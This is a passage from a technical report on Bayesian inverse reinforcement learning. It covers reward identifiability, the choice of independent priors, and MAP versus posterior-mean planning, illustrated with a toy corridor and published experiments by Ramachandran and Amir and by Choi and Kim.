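is the one reward under which $\pi$ is optimal and $v$ is its value function, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the randomness bonus. They add a count that makes the result easy to believe. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, while the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $n$. In the corridor, six unknowns less three observed frequencies leave three.

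They also show how to resolve this ambiguity with a second demonstrator. Suppose two demonstrators share a reward but have different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each yields a formula like the one above with its own unknown $v$, and setting the two formulas equal gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. If the environments differ enough that these equations leave only trivial ambiguity (the paper calls such a pair value-distinguishing), the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. The corridor and its rewired twin meet this condition, as solving the six equations by hand confirms. An observer who watched the driver under both wirings could therefore tell whether she wants cell 3 or dislikes a button, without assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Watching a second driver with the same reward and a different discount factor would work equally well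 here, if anyone could establish independently that the two rewards were the same.

How well this works in practice depends on how different the environments are. Estimated policies always contain some error, and Cao and colleagues point out that if the linear system is close to degenerate, small errors in the frequencies can cause large errors in the reward. For example, a corridor in which the wires cross on one press in a thousand might satisfy the theorem but be of little use.

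Kim and colleagues found another way to identify the reward, for deterministic environments with a fixed starting state and a finite horizon. An entropy-regularised demonstrator in such an environment follows each possible path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the observer can infer path totals, up to a constant, from path frequencies. Recovering the rewards of single steps from these totals requires a sufficiently varied collection of paths. Whether the paths are varied enough depends on a graph whose points are the state-action pairs, with an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If every point can be reached from every other by following arrows, the observer can identify the step rewards up to a constant, at any long enough horizon, exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop.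 A single loop of length 1 makes the graph aperiodic, so Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist who studies mice in a maze to give the mouse the option of staying where it is. The corridor has such loops at both end walls, and a horizon of six steps satisfies their condition.

This does not contradict the formula with its $n$ free numbers, because the last step of an episode has no future to consider. On that step, a driver who wants cell 3 gets the same reward from either button and presses at random, while a driver who dislikes "left" still avoids it. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions, provided that the observer knows the reward at the end and the actions differ enough in their effects. The timing requirements are the demanding part, and few recordings of people at work are guaranteed to meet them. The demonstrator must plan for a definite final step, under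 a reward that does not change over time, and the observer must know which step that is.

Randomness in the environment can also make a reward impossible to infer from behaviour. Kim and colleagues describe an MDP in which every action leads to a uniformly random state, and one state has a reward ten points higher than the rest. The demonstrator's actions don't affect her chance of reaching that state, so she chooses at random, as she would if all states had the same reward.

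Asking questions gives information about $\psi$ without any change of environment. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares short fragments of behaviour, with the same Boltzmann-style noise in her answers. They prove that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, because a fragment can be a single step or empty. For example, the driver can be asked whether she prefers one press of "left" in cell 3 or nothing, where the press is worth 1 to her under the goal reward and −0.5 under the button reward. Comparisons between whole trajectories are less informative, because they cannot rule out shaping whose potential is equal across starting states. Both results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

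All these theorems describe the limit of unlimited data. A real observer has perhaps a few dozen button presses, and Bajgar and colleagues stress that a limited set of demonstrations adds a separate source of uncertainty. With so few presses, the prior influences the estimate of $\phi$ as well as that of $\psi$, though further demonstrations can correct its influence only on $\phi$.

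## Independent priors: uniform, Gaussian, Laplace and Beta

The simplest way to write down a prior over reward functions is to treat the reward of each state as a separate draw from one distribution. Ramachandran and Amir gave most of their priors this form, in which the density of a whole reward function is a product with one factor per state:

$$p(R)=\prod_{s} p\big(R(s)\big).$$

The argument for independent priors uses the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution that assumes the least beyond what the observer knows. If the observer knows only the distribution of each state's reward, the joint distribution with the highest entropy is the one in which the rewards are independent, so that learning the reward of one state gives no information about any other.

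Independence is also convenient because the logarithm of the prior becomes a sum with one term per state. Richer priors can be awkward to compute with. The variational method of Bajgar and colleagues must measure how far the approximate posterior is from the prior, which they note is hard when the state space is continuous.

### The four densities

Maximum entropy does not settle what the single distribution should be, so Ramachandran and Amir match it to the kind of problem. For an observer with no opinion about the rewards except a bound $R_{\max}$ on their size, they recommend the uniform prior,

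$$p(r)=\frac{1}{2R_{\max}}\quad\text{for } -R_{\max}\le r\le R_{\max}.$$

An observer who does not want to name a bound can, they suggest, try the improper prior $p(R)=1$ for every reward function whatever. ("Improper" means that the density does not integrate to 1.)

In many real problems most states have negligible rewards, and for these they recommend a Gaussian or a Laplace prior:

$$p_{\text{Gauss}}(r)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad p_{\text{Laplace}}(r)=\frac{1}{4\sigma}\,e^{-|r|/2\sigma}.$$

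The Gaussian and Laplace priors both peak at zero, but they treat large rewards differently. A reward of 1 in one state has a sum of squares of 1, while rewards of ½ in two states have a sum of squares of 0.5, so the Gaussian prior gives the spread-out reward a higher density. The sum of absolute values is 1 in both cases, so the Laplace prior gives them the same density. The Laplace density also has a sharp corner at zero, which can keep a reward's most probable posterior value at exactly zero and links this prior to other ways of preferring simple rewards.

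Their last suggestion is for planning problems, where most states have low or negative rewards and a few goal states have high ones. A Beta distribution can have peaks at both ends of its range, and they use

$$p(r)=\frac{1}{\pi R_{\max}}\Big(\frac{r}{R_{\max}}\Big)^{-1/2}\Big(1-\frac{r}{R_{\max}}\Big)^{-1/2}\quad\text{for } 0<r<R_{\max}.$$

(The constants in front of the Laplace and Beta densities are corrections. Those in the 2007 paper do not make the densities integrate to 1, which is harmless there because the paper's sampling algorithm uses only ratios.)

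This formula does not quite match its description. It is symmetric about $R_{\max}/2$, so in a corridor of 100 cells the observer would expect about 50 to have rewards in the upper half of the range. Unequal exponents would better describe a world with few goals. If the exponents are −0.9 and −0.1 instead of both −½, the density still peaks at both ends, but the average reward falls to a tenth of $R_{\max}$. The range would also have to shift downwards to allow negative rewards.

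In the corridor with two buttons, unlimited demonstrations at a known β narrow a reward that depends only on the cell down to $(c,\,c,\,1+c)$, where $c$ can be any number. The prior density alone determines which values of $c$ are most probable.

| Prior for each cell | Most probable $c$ | Rewards of cells 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | every value from −1 to 0 equally | from (−1, −1, 0) to (0, 0, 1) |
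| Gaussian, mean 0 | −1/3 | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) |
| Laplace, centre 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Beta on [0, 1] | 0, the only value that fits | (0, 0, 1) |

The value of $c$ matters once the corridor has a door that lets the driver leave for good and earn nothing afterwards. Under the most probable Gaussian reward, staying is worth −1/6 from cell 1, so an apprentice there would leave. Under the Laplace reward, staying is worth 0.5, so the apprentice would drive to cell 3.

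A common reason for centring priors at zero is that a state about which there is little information should carry no reward. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which infers the rewards of several interacting agents, gives this reason for using independent Gaussians with mean zero, and describes the choice as safer than assuming incentives in states nobody can reach. But whether a reward of zero is neutral depends on the other rewards. When the estimates for familiar states are negative, as they are here for cells 1 and 2, an unfamiliar state with a reward of zero looks better than those states.

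### Why a flat prior needs bounds

The improper prior $p(R)=1$ does not work with the Boltzmann likelihood, because their product has an infinite integral however many demonstrations there are. Some improper priors are harmless because their product with the likelihood has a finite integral.

To see why, split each reward function into a part $R_0$ whose entries sum to zero and a constant $c$ added to every state. Adding a constant is potential shaping with the same potential in every state, so it leaves the likelihood unchanged, and $p(D\mid R_0+c)=p(D\mid R_0)$. Up to a fixed factor, the normalising integral is therefore

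$$\int p(D\mid R)\,dR \;\propto\; \int p(D\mid R_0)\left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}dc\right)dR_0=\infty .$$

Setting the reward of one state to zero by convention removes the constant, but it does not always make the integral finite. Suppose the driver pressed "right" in every observation. Scaling up the goal reward then raises the likelihood toward 1. The same happens for every reward under which "right" is strictly better in each cell. These rewards fill an unbounded cone, so the integral over them still diverges. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) rejects the constant prior for the same reason, that the set of rewards consistent with a policy is unbounded.

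Ramachandran and Amir's sampler would run with the improper prior without an error message, because it compares the posterior density at neighbouring points and never calculates the normalising constant. Its random walk would drift along the directions in which the density does not fall, and the average of the samples would depend on how long the sampler ran.

### Reliability and width are one setting

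A bounded or bell-shaped prior avoids this, but someone has to choose its width. The width is not separate from the rationality coefficient β. Multiply both sides of the Bellman equation by β, which can move inside the maximum because it is not negative:

$$\beta Q^*(s,a)=\beta R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}\beta Q^*(s',a').$$

This is the Bellman equation for the reward $\beta R$, with $\beta Q^*$ as its solution. The solution is unique, so

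$$Q^*(\beta R)=\beta\,Q^*(R).$$

The Boltzmann likelihood contains β only in the product $\beta Q^*(R)$, so it depends on β and the reward only through $\beta R$. If the prior on R has width σ, the prior on $\beta R$ has width $\beta\sigma$. An observer with β = 4 and rewards bounded by 1 therefore reaches the same posterior for $\beta R$ as one with β = 1 and rewards bounded by 4. Their apprentices also behave identically, since multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes no optimal policy. Widening the prior to be more open-minded about the reward therefore has the same effect as assuming a more reliable demonstrator.

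Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their sampler converges quickly requires the bound $R_{\max}$ to shrink in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of states. Shrinking the bound while β stays fixed has the same effect as dividing β by $N$. With 1,000 states, $R_{\max}=1/1000$, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, no two Q-values can differ by more than 0.02, so every reward function the prior allows predicts almost random behaviour. The posterior would then stay close to the prior, whatever the demonstrations were. Ramachandran and Amir say that the condition is hardly a restriction, because one can rescale the rewards afterwards without changing the optimal policy, but rescaling does not recover the information lost from the demonstrations.

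An observer who is unsure of β can put a prior on it too. *Inference of Altruism* places an exponential prior on its entropy parameter, reflecting the assumption that people mostly act with confidence and only occasionally inconsistently. In the single-agent model, the demonstrations still determine only the product of reliability (β) and strength of preference, so the split between them depends on the priors on β and the reward.

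The prior mean can also set the scale. In a simulated car race with 3,150 states, Choi and Kim described the reward by five weights, for reaching the goal, leaving the track and driving at each of three speeds. They gave each weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1. The mean was 1 for the goal weight, because they assumed that the observer knows the driver is heading for the goal, and 0 for the other four. For a driver with true weights (1, 0, 0, 0, 0.1), the most probable weights were (1.00, −0.19, −0.03, −0.13, 0.29). The goal weight stayed at its prior mean, which had been chosen to match the true value, while the weight for high speed was nearly three times its true value.

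### One choice between two actions

A single decision is enough to show how the priors respond to data. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two actions with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and nothing follows from the choice, so that the Q-values are simply the rewards. Let β = 1 and $d=r_1-r_2$. She picks action 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. If an observer sees her pick it $n$ times and never sees her pick the other, the log-likelihood is

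$$-n\ln\!\big(1+e^{-d}\big).$$

This rises with $d$ but levels off at zero. The MAP reward is the pair $(r_1,r_2)$ that maximises the sum of this term and the log prior.

For independent standard Gaussians, the log prior subtracts $(r_1^2+r_2^2)/2$. For a given $d$, the cheapest choice is $r_1=d/2$ and $r_2=-d/2$, which subtracts $d^2/4$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{n}{1+e^{d}}=\frac{d}{2}.$$

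For Laplace densities proportional to $e^{-|r|}$, the log prior subtracts at least $|d|$ from the log posterior. At $d=0$ the log-likelihood rises with slope $n/2$ and the penalty with slope 1, so the estimate of $d$ is zero for $n \le 2$. For larger $n$, setting the two slopes equal, $n/(1+e^d)=1$, gives $d=\ln(n-1)$. Uniform priors on [−1, 1] add no penalty inside the range, so the estimate is the corner $r_1=1$, $r_2=-1$.

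| Times action 1 chosen | Gaussian estimate of $d$ | Laplace estimate of $d$ | Uniform estimate of $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.13 | 2.20 | 2 |
| 100 | 3.91 | 4.60 | 2 |

The Laplace estimate stays at zero for the first two observations, but with plenty of evidence it is larger than the Gaussian estimate, because the Laplace penalty grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $d^2$. The uniform prior produces the largest estimate after one observation and the smallest after a hundred. Its bounds limit $d$ to at most 2, so the predicted chance of action 1 cannot exceed 88%.

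All these numbers depend on β. If β is 4, the Gaussian estimate of $d$ after one observation falls slightly, from 0.68 to 0.62, but the predicted chance of action 1 rises from 66% to 92%. The Laplace estimate also moves away from zero after the first observation instead of the third.

The estimates also depend on whether the observer maximises the joint posterior for the two rewards or the posterior for their difference, $d$. If both rewards are uniform on [−1, 1], their difference has a triangular prior density, highest at 0 and falling to 0 at −2 and 2. After one observation, the posterior for $d$ peaks at 0, while the joint posterior peaks at a point where $d=2$. With the Laplace prior, the estimate of $d$ after one observation is 0 from the joint posterior and 0.57 from the posterior for $d$. Only the Gaussian prior gives the same estimate either way. With the Beta prior, the joint posterior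 has no peak because its density is infinite wherever either reward is at an end of its range, even where $r_1$ is the lower of the two. An observer who uses that prior needs another summary, such as the posterior mean.

### Priors in algorithms that do not mention them

A MAP estimate maximises a measure of fit to the data plus the log prior. An algorithm that maximises a measure of fit minus a penalty on the reward does the same calculation, even if it wasn't designed as Bayesian inference. A penalty on absolute values corresponds to a Laplace prior, a penalty on squares to a Gaussian prior, and bounds without a penalty to a uniform prior.

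Ramachandran and Amir state a result of this kind about Ng and Russell's method. If the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows her whole policy, they say, the method returns the MAP reward under a Laplace prior. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, write the method as

$$\max_R\;\sum_s\sum_{a\ne\pi(s)}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))-Q^\pi(s,a)\big]-\lambda\sum_{s,a}|R(s,a)|,$$

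subject to the conditions that π is optimal and that no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size. (Ng and Russell used the margin over the next-best action, where this version adds up the margins over all other actions, because the original can fail when several policies are optimal.) The last term is the Laplace penalty. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, it encourages a reward that is zero in all but a few states, and raising λ makes the reward simpler.

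The measure of fit corresponds less well to the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir give no proof of the equivalence, and the two-action example suggests that it needs a likelihood other than the Boltzmann one. There the margin is $d$ and the smallest penalty is $\lambda d$, so the program maximises $(1-\lambda)d$. It returns the largest difference the bounds allow if $\lambda$ is below 1, and zero if $\lambda$ is above 1. The Boltzmann likelihood with a Laplace prior gives $\ln(n-1)$ instead, because its log-likelihood levels off as $d$ grows, whereas the margin does not.

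Choi and Kim deal with this in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by letting the likelihood vary by algorithm. They make it proportional to $\exp(\beta f)$, where $f$ is the algorithm's measure of fit, and list the prior that each algorithm then implies.

| Algorithm | Measure of fit $f$ | Implied prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories | the demonstrator's value minus the best achievable value | uniform |
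| Maximum margin planning, without its loss term | the same difference, or its square | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | the smallest difference, over the features of the reward, between the best policy's total and the demonstrator's | uniform |
| Policy matching | minus the squared difference between predicted and observed action frequencies | uniform |
| Maximum entropy IRL | the log-probability of the demonstrations under a maximum-entropy model of paths | uniform |

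The uniform entry for Ng and Russell and the Laplace prior of 2007 are consistent because they concern different algorithms. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* contains three algorithms, two for a fully known policy and one for a policy known only through a sample of trajectories. The program above, with its penalty on absolute values, is for the known-policy case. The trajectory algorithm describes the reward by a set of weights, requires each weight to lie between −1 and 1, and adds no other penalty, so its implied prior is uniform over those bounds.

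In this table, "uniform" means only that the algorithm adds no prior preference among rewards, so the MAP estimate is the reward with the highest likelihood. If the weights have no bounds, the full posterior may not exist, but an algorithm that searches only for the peak never has to compute it.

The Gaussian entry for maximum margin planning has a more serious problem. The demonstrator's value cannot exceed the best achievable value, so $f$ is at most zero. It reaches zero when all the weights are zero, because every policy then has zero value, and the Gaussian prior also peaks there. If the demonstrator's value is estimated exactly, the MAP reward is therefore zero everywhere. The loss term, which the equivalence leaves out, would normally prevent this.

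### Random MDPs in 2007

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's on randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. They drew the true rewards independently from a Gaussian and simulated two imperfect demonstrators. One learned by trial and error using Q-learning, with a learning rate that brought it reasonably close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The other looked only $k$ steps ahead, with $k$ slightly below the horizon.

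The Bayesian method used a uniform prior, which did not match the distribution that generated the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir still report substantially lower reward error and policy loss than with Ng and Russell's method, but they show this only in plots, without numbers. They also checked the posterior in a 16-state MDP. For two of the states, they plotted rewards sampled from it next to the generated rewards that had led the demonstrator to the same trajectory, and the two sets of points looked alike.

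The experiment shows that a Bayesian method can do well with a prior of the wrong shape. It gives little information about the prior itself, because the two methods also differ in their likelihood and in how they choose an estimate. The reward errors also depend partly on where the bounds on the rewards were set, because a linear program pushes rewards towards the limits its constraints and penalty allow, whereas averaging over a posterior pulls them towards the middle. The 2007 paper compares priors directly only in simulated adventure games, where an Ising prior, which links neighbouring states, had lower reward error than the independent uniform and Gaussian priors.

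### Gridworlds with the right prior

Choi and Kim's gridworld experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the prior. An agent moves north, south, east or west on a square grid, but with probability 0.3 the move fails and the agent goes in a random direction. The grid is divided into equal square regions, and every cell in a region has the same reward, so the reward function has one weight per region. Choi and Kim drew the weights from a Gaussian with mean zero and, according to the paper, variance 0.1, limited to the range from −1 to 1. The discount factor was 0.99. Each data set contained 10 trajectories of 50 steps, and the results are averages over 10 data sets.

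They computed MAP rewards with the Boltzmann likelihood under a uniform prior and under the Gaussian that had generated the weights. The last two columns of the table below were added for this report. They give the approximate reward error of an observer who ignores the demonstrations and guesses zero for every weight. This error is σ√m for m weights, and each column uses a different reading of the "0.1".

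| Grid and number of weights | Reward error, uniform | Reward error, Gaussian | Policy loss, uniform | Policy loss, Gaussian | Error of guessing zeros if σ² = 0.1 | Error of guessing zeros if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24×24, 36 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 24×24, 144 | 8.46 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 3.79 | 1.20 |
| 24×24, 576 | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 | 7.59 | 2.40 |
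| 32×32, 64 | 5.68 | 0.94 | 1.63 | 0.41 | 2.53 | 0.80 |
| 32×32, 256 | 10.50 | 1.62 | 1.34 | 0.77 | 5.06 | 1.60 |
| 32×32, 1,024 | 18.21 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.87 | 10.12 | 3.20 |

The Gaussian prior reduces reward error by a factor of five to seven, and Choi and Kim conclude that the algorithms with the true prior found weights close to the true ones. That conclusion depends on whether 0.1 is the variance or the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the Gaussian estimates are much better than guessing zero for every weight. If it is actually the standard deviation, they are about as far from the true weights as zeros would be, and farther with 36 weights.

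The second reading seems more likely, though this is an inference from the numbers and Choi and Kim do not discuss it. The 576-weight problem has one weight per cell, and 500 steps cannot visit every cell, yet under the first reading the demonstrations would have removed 90% of the squared error. The errors for the largest problems also match σ = 0.1 almost exactly, as do those of the other methods with a Gaussian prior, which range from 2.30 to 2.38 in the 576-weight problem.

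The results for maximum margin planning support the same conclusion. Its reward errors on the smaller grid, 0.85, 1.26 and 2.38, are close to those of the Gaussian MAP estimate, but its policy losses, 10.74, 16.32 and 13.72, are the highest in each column. Choi and Kim blame the small amount of training data. Weights near zero would also produce a low reward error and a poor policy, so in this experiment a low reward error is not evidence that a method has learned what the demonstrator wants.

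Policy loss is therefore the better measure, and by that measure the benefit of the Gaussian prior is smaller but more believable. The prior makes no useful difference with 36 weights, but it cuts the loss by more than half with 576, where there is less than one demonstrated step per weight. The pattern is similar with two other likelihoods. Across all three, the version with the Gaussian prior has the lower policy loss in 16 of 18 comparisons, although for the other two likelihoods the algorithms being compared may also differ in how they search for the best weights. Choi and Kim could report the posterior mean for only four of the six problems, and there the Gaussian prior helped in the two with more weights and hurt in the two with fewer.

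Even these gains are a best case, because the prior was the same distribution that generated the rewards. An observer of a real driver has no such distribution to use as a prior.

### Neutral about rewards, partial about behaviour

A uniform prior over rewards is not neutral about behaviour, even though it looks fair. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some environments, when the reward for each state and action is drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], some policies are more likely to be optimal than others. They give a corresponding result for the Boltzmann demonstrator and say that the argument also applies to rewards that depend on states alone.

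The corridor is such an environment. Its three cells have independent rewards, and pressing "right" everywhere is optimal when $r_3\ge r_2$ and $r_2+r_3\ge 2r_1$. Each condition holds with probability ½. Exchanging $r_2$ and $r_3$ reverses the first condition and leaves the second unchanged, so the two are independent and hold together with probability ¼. Similar arguments give the remaining probabilities.

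| Buttons in cells 1, 2 and 3 | What the cart does | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | goes to cell 3 and stays | 1/4 |
| left, left, left | goes to cell 1 and stays | 1/4 |
| right, right, left | ends up alternating between cells 2 and 3 | 1/6 |
| right, left, left | ends up alternating between cells 1 and 2 | 1/6 |
| left, right, right | stays at either end, and goes right from the middle | 1/12 |
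| left, left, right | stays at either end, and goes left from the middle | 1/12 |
| either remaining combination | | 0 |

The calculation uses only independence and symmetry, so it gives the same probabilities for the uniform, Gaussian, Laplace and Beta priors above. If the demonstrator never errs, the shape of the density does not affect these expectations.

Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that treat policies evenly. For the Boltzmann demonstrator, they replace the bound on rewards with separate bounds on the optimal value of each state and on how much worse each action is than the best. In the earlier notation, these are bounds on ψ and φ. Among rewards consistent with a fully known policy, φ is fixed and ψ is spread evenly around zero, so the average reward is φ alone. Up to scale, it is

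$$\bar R(s,a)=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

This needs only the frequencies of the demonstrator's choices, without sampling or a model of the environment. In the corridor with β = 4, it gives −1, −3 and −2 for pressing "left" in the three cells and 0 for pressing "right". These values are four times the button reward, so an apprentice that plans with them also keeps pressing "right" after the rewiring, with the same policy loss of 2.5. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations on a 10×10 grid, their method likewise tends to replay the demonstrator's actions when the arrow actions move the agent in the opposite direction from before.

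The paper presents its prior as a reasonable compromise when the observer knows nothing else, and does not claim that real rewards follow it. It also notes that the prior's even treatment of policies may not carry over to a new environment, which limits its appeal for an apprentice that has to act in one.

An independent Gaussian prior on the six cell-and-button rewards does no better after the rewiring. Given unlimited demonstrations and a known β, its posterior mean is −1/7, −2/7 and −1/14 for "left" in cells 1, 2 and 3, and −1/14, 3/14 and 5/14 for "right". With the wires swapped, an apprentice that plans with these numbers moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 instead of settling in cell 3. It also loses 2.5. Similar priors are still in use in neighbouring fields. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), on preparing an agent for tasks that nobody has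 specified yet, includes one called "white noise" and describes it as very agnostic.

The old demonstrations give the apprentice a reason to value pressing "right" in cell 3, where that button kept the cart in place. In the rewired corridor, "left" keeps it there, but an independent prior gives the apprentice no reason to connect the driver's liking for one button in cell 3 with the driver's liking for the other. A reward that depends only on the cell makes the two values equal, which is the strongest possible departure from independence and lets the apprentice find its way back to cell 3.

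## From a distribution over rewards to a policy

To act, the apprentice needs a rule that turns the posterior over rewards into a policy, and the prior affects behaviour only through that rule. One option is to plan for the posterior mean reward. Another is to plan for the MAP reward. A third is to look for a policy that does tolerably well even if the true reward is an unfavourable one.

These rules can disagree about the same posterior. In the rewired corridor, for example, the prior and unlimited demonstrations might leave two candidates, the goal reward with probability $q$ and the button reward with probability $1-q$. From cell 1, the apprentice can press "right" and stay at the wall, which is worth 0 under both rewards, or press "left" and drive to cell 3, which is worth 0.5 under the goal reward and −0.875 under the button reward. An apprentice that plans for the mean reward drives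 if $0.5q > 0.875(1-q)$, or $q$ above about 0.64. One that plans for the more probable reward drives if $q$ is above 0.5. One that plans for the worst case stays at the wall unless $q$ is exactly 1.

### Planning for the mean reward

Ramachandran and Amir proved that the first rule minimises expected policy loss. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value is linear in the reward, so the expectation can move inside:

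$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s,R)\big]=V^\pi(s,\bar R),\qquad \bar R=\mathbb{E}[R\mid D].$$

The policy that is optimal for $\bar R$ maximises the right-hand side in every state at once. Now add up the losses over states and take the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s V^*(s,R)-V^\pi(s,R)\Big]=\sum_s\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s,R)\big]-\sum_s V^\pi(s,\bar R).$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the optimal policy for $\bar R$ maximises the second, so this policy minimises the expected loss. The same argument works if some starting states count for more than others.

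The theorem as stated is broader than this, covering every norm $p$, where $p=1$ adds up the losses, $p=2$ takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and $p=\infty$ keeps only the largest. The published proof shows that the policy maximises expected value in each state, and the result is then extended to all $p$ without further argument. That step fails because norms other than $p=1$ are not linear in the losses.

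A small example shows the failure. An apprentice starts in cell A or cell B, and from either it can leave for a reward of 0 or enter an adjoining room. With probability 0.4, both rooms are worth 1. With probability 0.3, A's room is worth −1 and B's is worth 0, and with probability 0.3, A's room is worth 0 and B's is worth −1. Each room has a mean reward of 0.1, so the mean-reward policy enters the adjoining room from either cell.

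| Policy | Expected loss, $p=1$ | Expected loss, $p=2$ | Expected loss, $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter both rooms | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Leave from both cells | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.4 |

Leaving concentrates the losses in a single scenario, which norms with $p>1$ penalise less than a plain sum does. Adjusting the probabilities gives a counterexample for any such $p$. The problem is limited, since Ramachandran and Amir used $p=1$ in their experiments, and all the norms agree when only one starting state matters.

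Two other conditions must hold. The apprentice must commit to its policy now, with no chance to learn more about the reward as it acts. The losses under different rewards must also be on a common scale, because a reward function whose values are ten times larger counts ten times as much in the average. When β is unknown, the prior sets that scale.

The rule is convenient because an ordinary planner can carry it out. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines reward functions that a designer has written separately for several environments, uses it for that reason. Its drawback is that two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same policy, however much they differ in spread.

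### The case for the most probable reward

Choi and Kim object that the mean averages over the whole space of rewards, including infinitely many that conflict with the demonstrations, so it can produce a policy that conflicts with them too. Their example is a chain of five states with a discount factor of 0.9. Action $a_1$ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and action $a_2$ always returns to the leftmost state, $s_1$. The true rewards are 0.1 in $s_1$, 1 in $s_5$ and 0 in the other three states, which makes $a_1$ optimal everywhere. The observer knows the three zeros and that the other two rewards lie between 0 and 1, and sees the optimal action in every state.

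With Gaussian priors of variance 1 centred on the true values, the optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses $a_2$ in $s_1$. With a uniform prior, it chooses $a_2$ in both $s_1$ and $s_2$. The MAP reward gives the right policy in both cases. Choosing $a_2$ in $s_1$ is wrong because it keeps the apprentice there for good. Solving the Bellman equations under the true reward gives a policy that does this a value of 1.0 from $s_1$, compared with 2.1 for the optimal policy.

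The example favors the MAP estimate over the mean. Choi and Kim's statement that the prior mean equals the true reward holds only before the two Gaussians are truncated at 0 and 1. Truncation leaves their peaks at 0.1 and 1 but moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54. Before any demonstrations, the MAP estimate is therefore the true reward, while the mean is a reward for which $a_2$ is optimal in all five states. The demonstrations then correct the mean's policy in four of the five.

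The outcome also depends on β, which represents how much the observer trusts the demonstrator to act optimally. The rewards that make her policy optimal are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so any average of them also makes her policy optimal. If β is large enough to confine the posterior to these rewards, her policy is optimal for the posterior mean. Her policy can be suboptimal for the mean only when a moderate β leaves some posterior probability on rewards under which she made a mistake.

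In their simulated car race, whose priors and weights appeared earlier, Choi and Kim used two demonstrators, one who preferred low speed and one who preferred high speed. Both rules recovered the slow driver's policy. For the fast driver they diverged:

| Driver | Steps to the goal | Steps at high speed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| MAP reward | 24.8 | 16.0 |
| Posterior mean | 33.0 | 22.2 |

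These are averages over 10 data sets of five trajectories each, and the differences are statistically significant at the 95% level. Yet the two reward estimates are similar. The ratio of the weight on high speed to the weight on the goal is 0.29 in the MAP reward and 0.33 in the mean reward, compared with a true ratio of 0.10. Both estimates give too much weight to speed, which is rewarded on every step, so both apprentices spend longer on the track than they should. The slightly higher ratio in the mean reward adds eight steps.

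The car race results show how closely each apprentice resembles the demonstrator, but not how much value it lost. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem is about expected value, averaged over all the rewards the demonstrator might have. An apprentice can do well on that average and still fail to copy a particular demonstrator, so the two results don't contradict each other. Ramachandran and Amir make the opposite complaint about MAP estimates, that a single peak represents the posterior poorly when it has several.

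Choi and Kim's gridworld results are harder to reconcile with the theorem. The MAP reward usually lost less value than the posterior mean, even with the prior that had generated the weights. On average, no rule can beat the exact posterior mean when the prior and the likelihood are both correct. But the simulated demonstrator followed an optimal policy, whereas the likelihood assumes a noisy one, and the mean was only an estimate from a sampler that converged slowly. Either could explain the result, as could chance.

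### States without evidence

Suppose some rewards had no influence on the demonstrator's choices, for example because they belong to a room built after she left. Like the uninformed part $\psi$, these rewards do not enter the likelihood, so if they are independent of the rest under the prior, their posterior mean is their prior mean. Let that mean be $m$ per step, and let the apprentice choose between staying in the room forever and leaving for a reward of zero. Staying has expected value $m/(1-\gamma)$, so an apprentice that plans for the mean stays if $m$ is positive and leaves if it is negative, regardless of the width of the prior.

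Someone who picks a prior for its shape may make this choice without noticing. Uniform, Gaussian and Laplace priors centred on zero leave the apprentice indifferent between the room and the exit. The Beta prior on $[0,R_{\max}]$ has a mean of $R_{\max}/2$, so the apprentice would seek out whatever it knows nothing about. Planning for the MAP reward uses the prior's peak instead of its mean, which can reverse the decision. If most rooms are mildly pleasant and a few are disastrous, the peak is positive but the mean may be negative.

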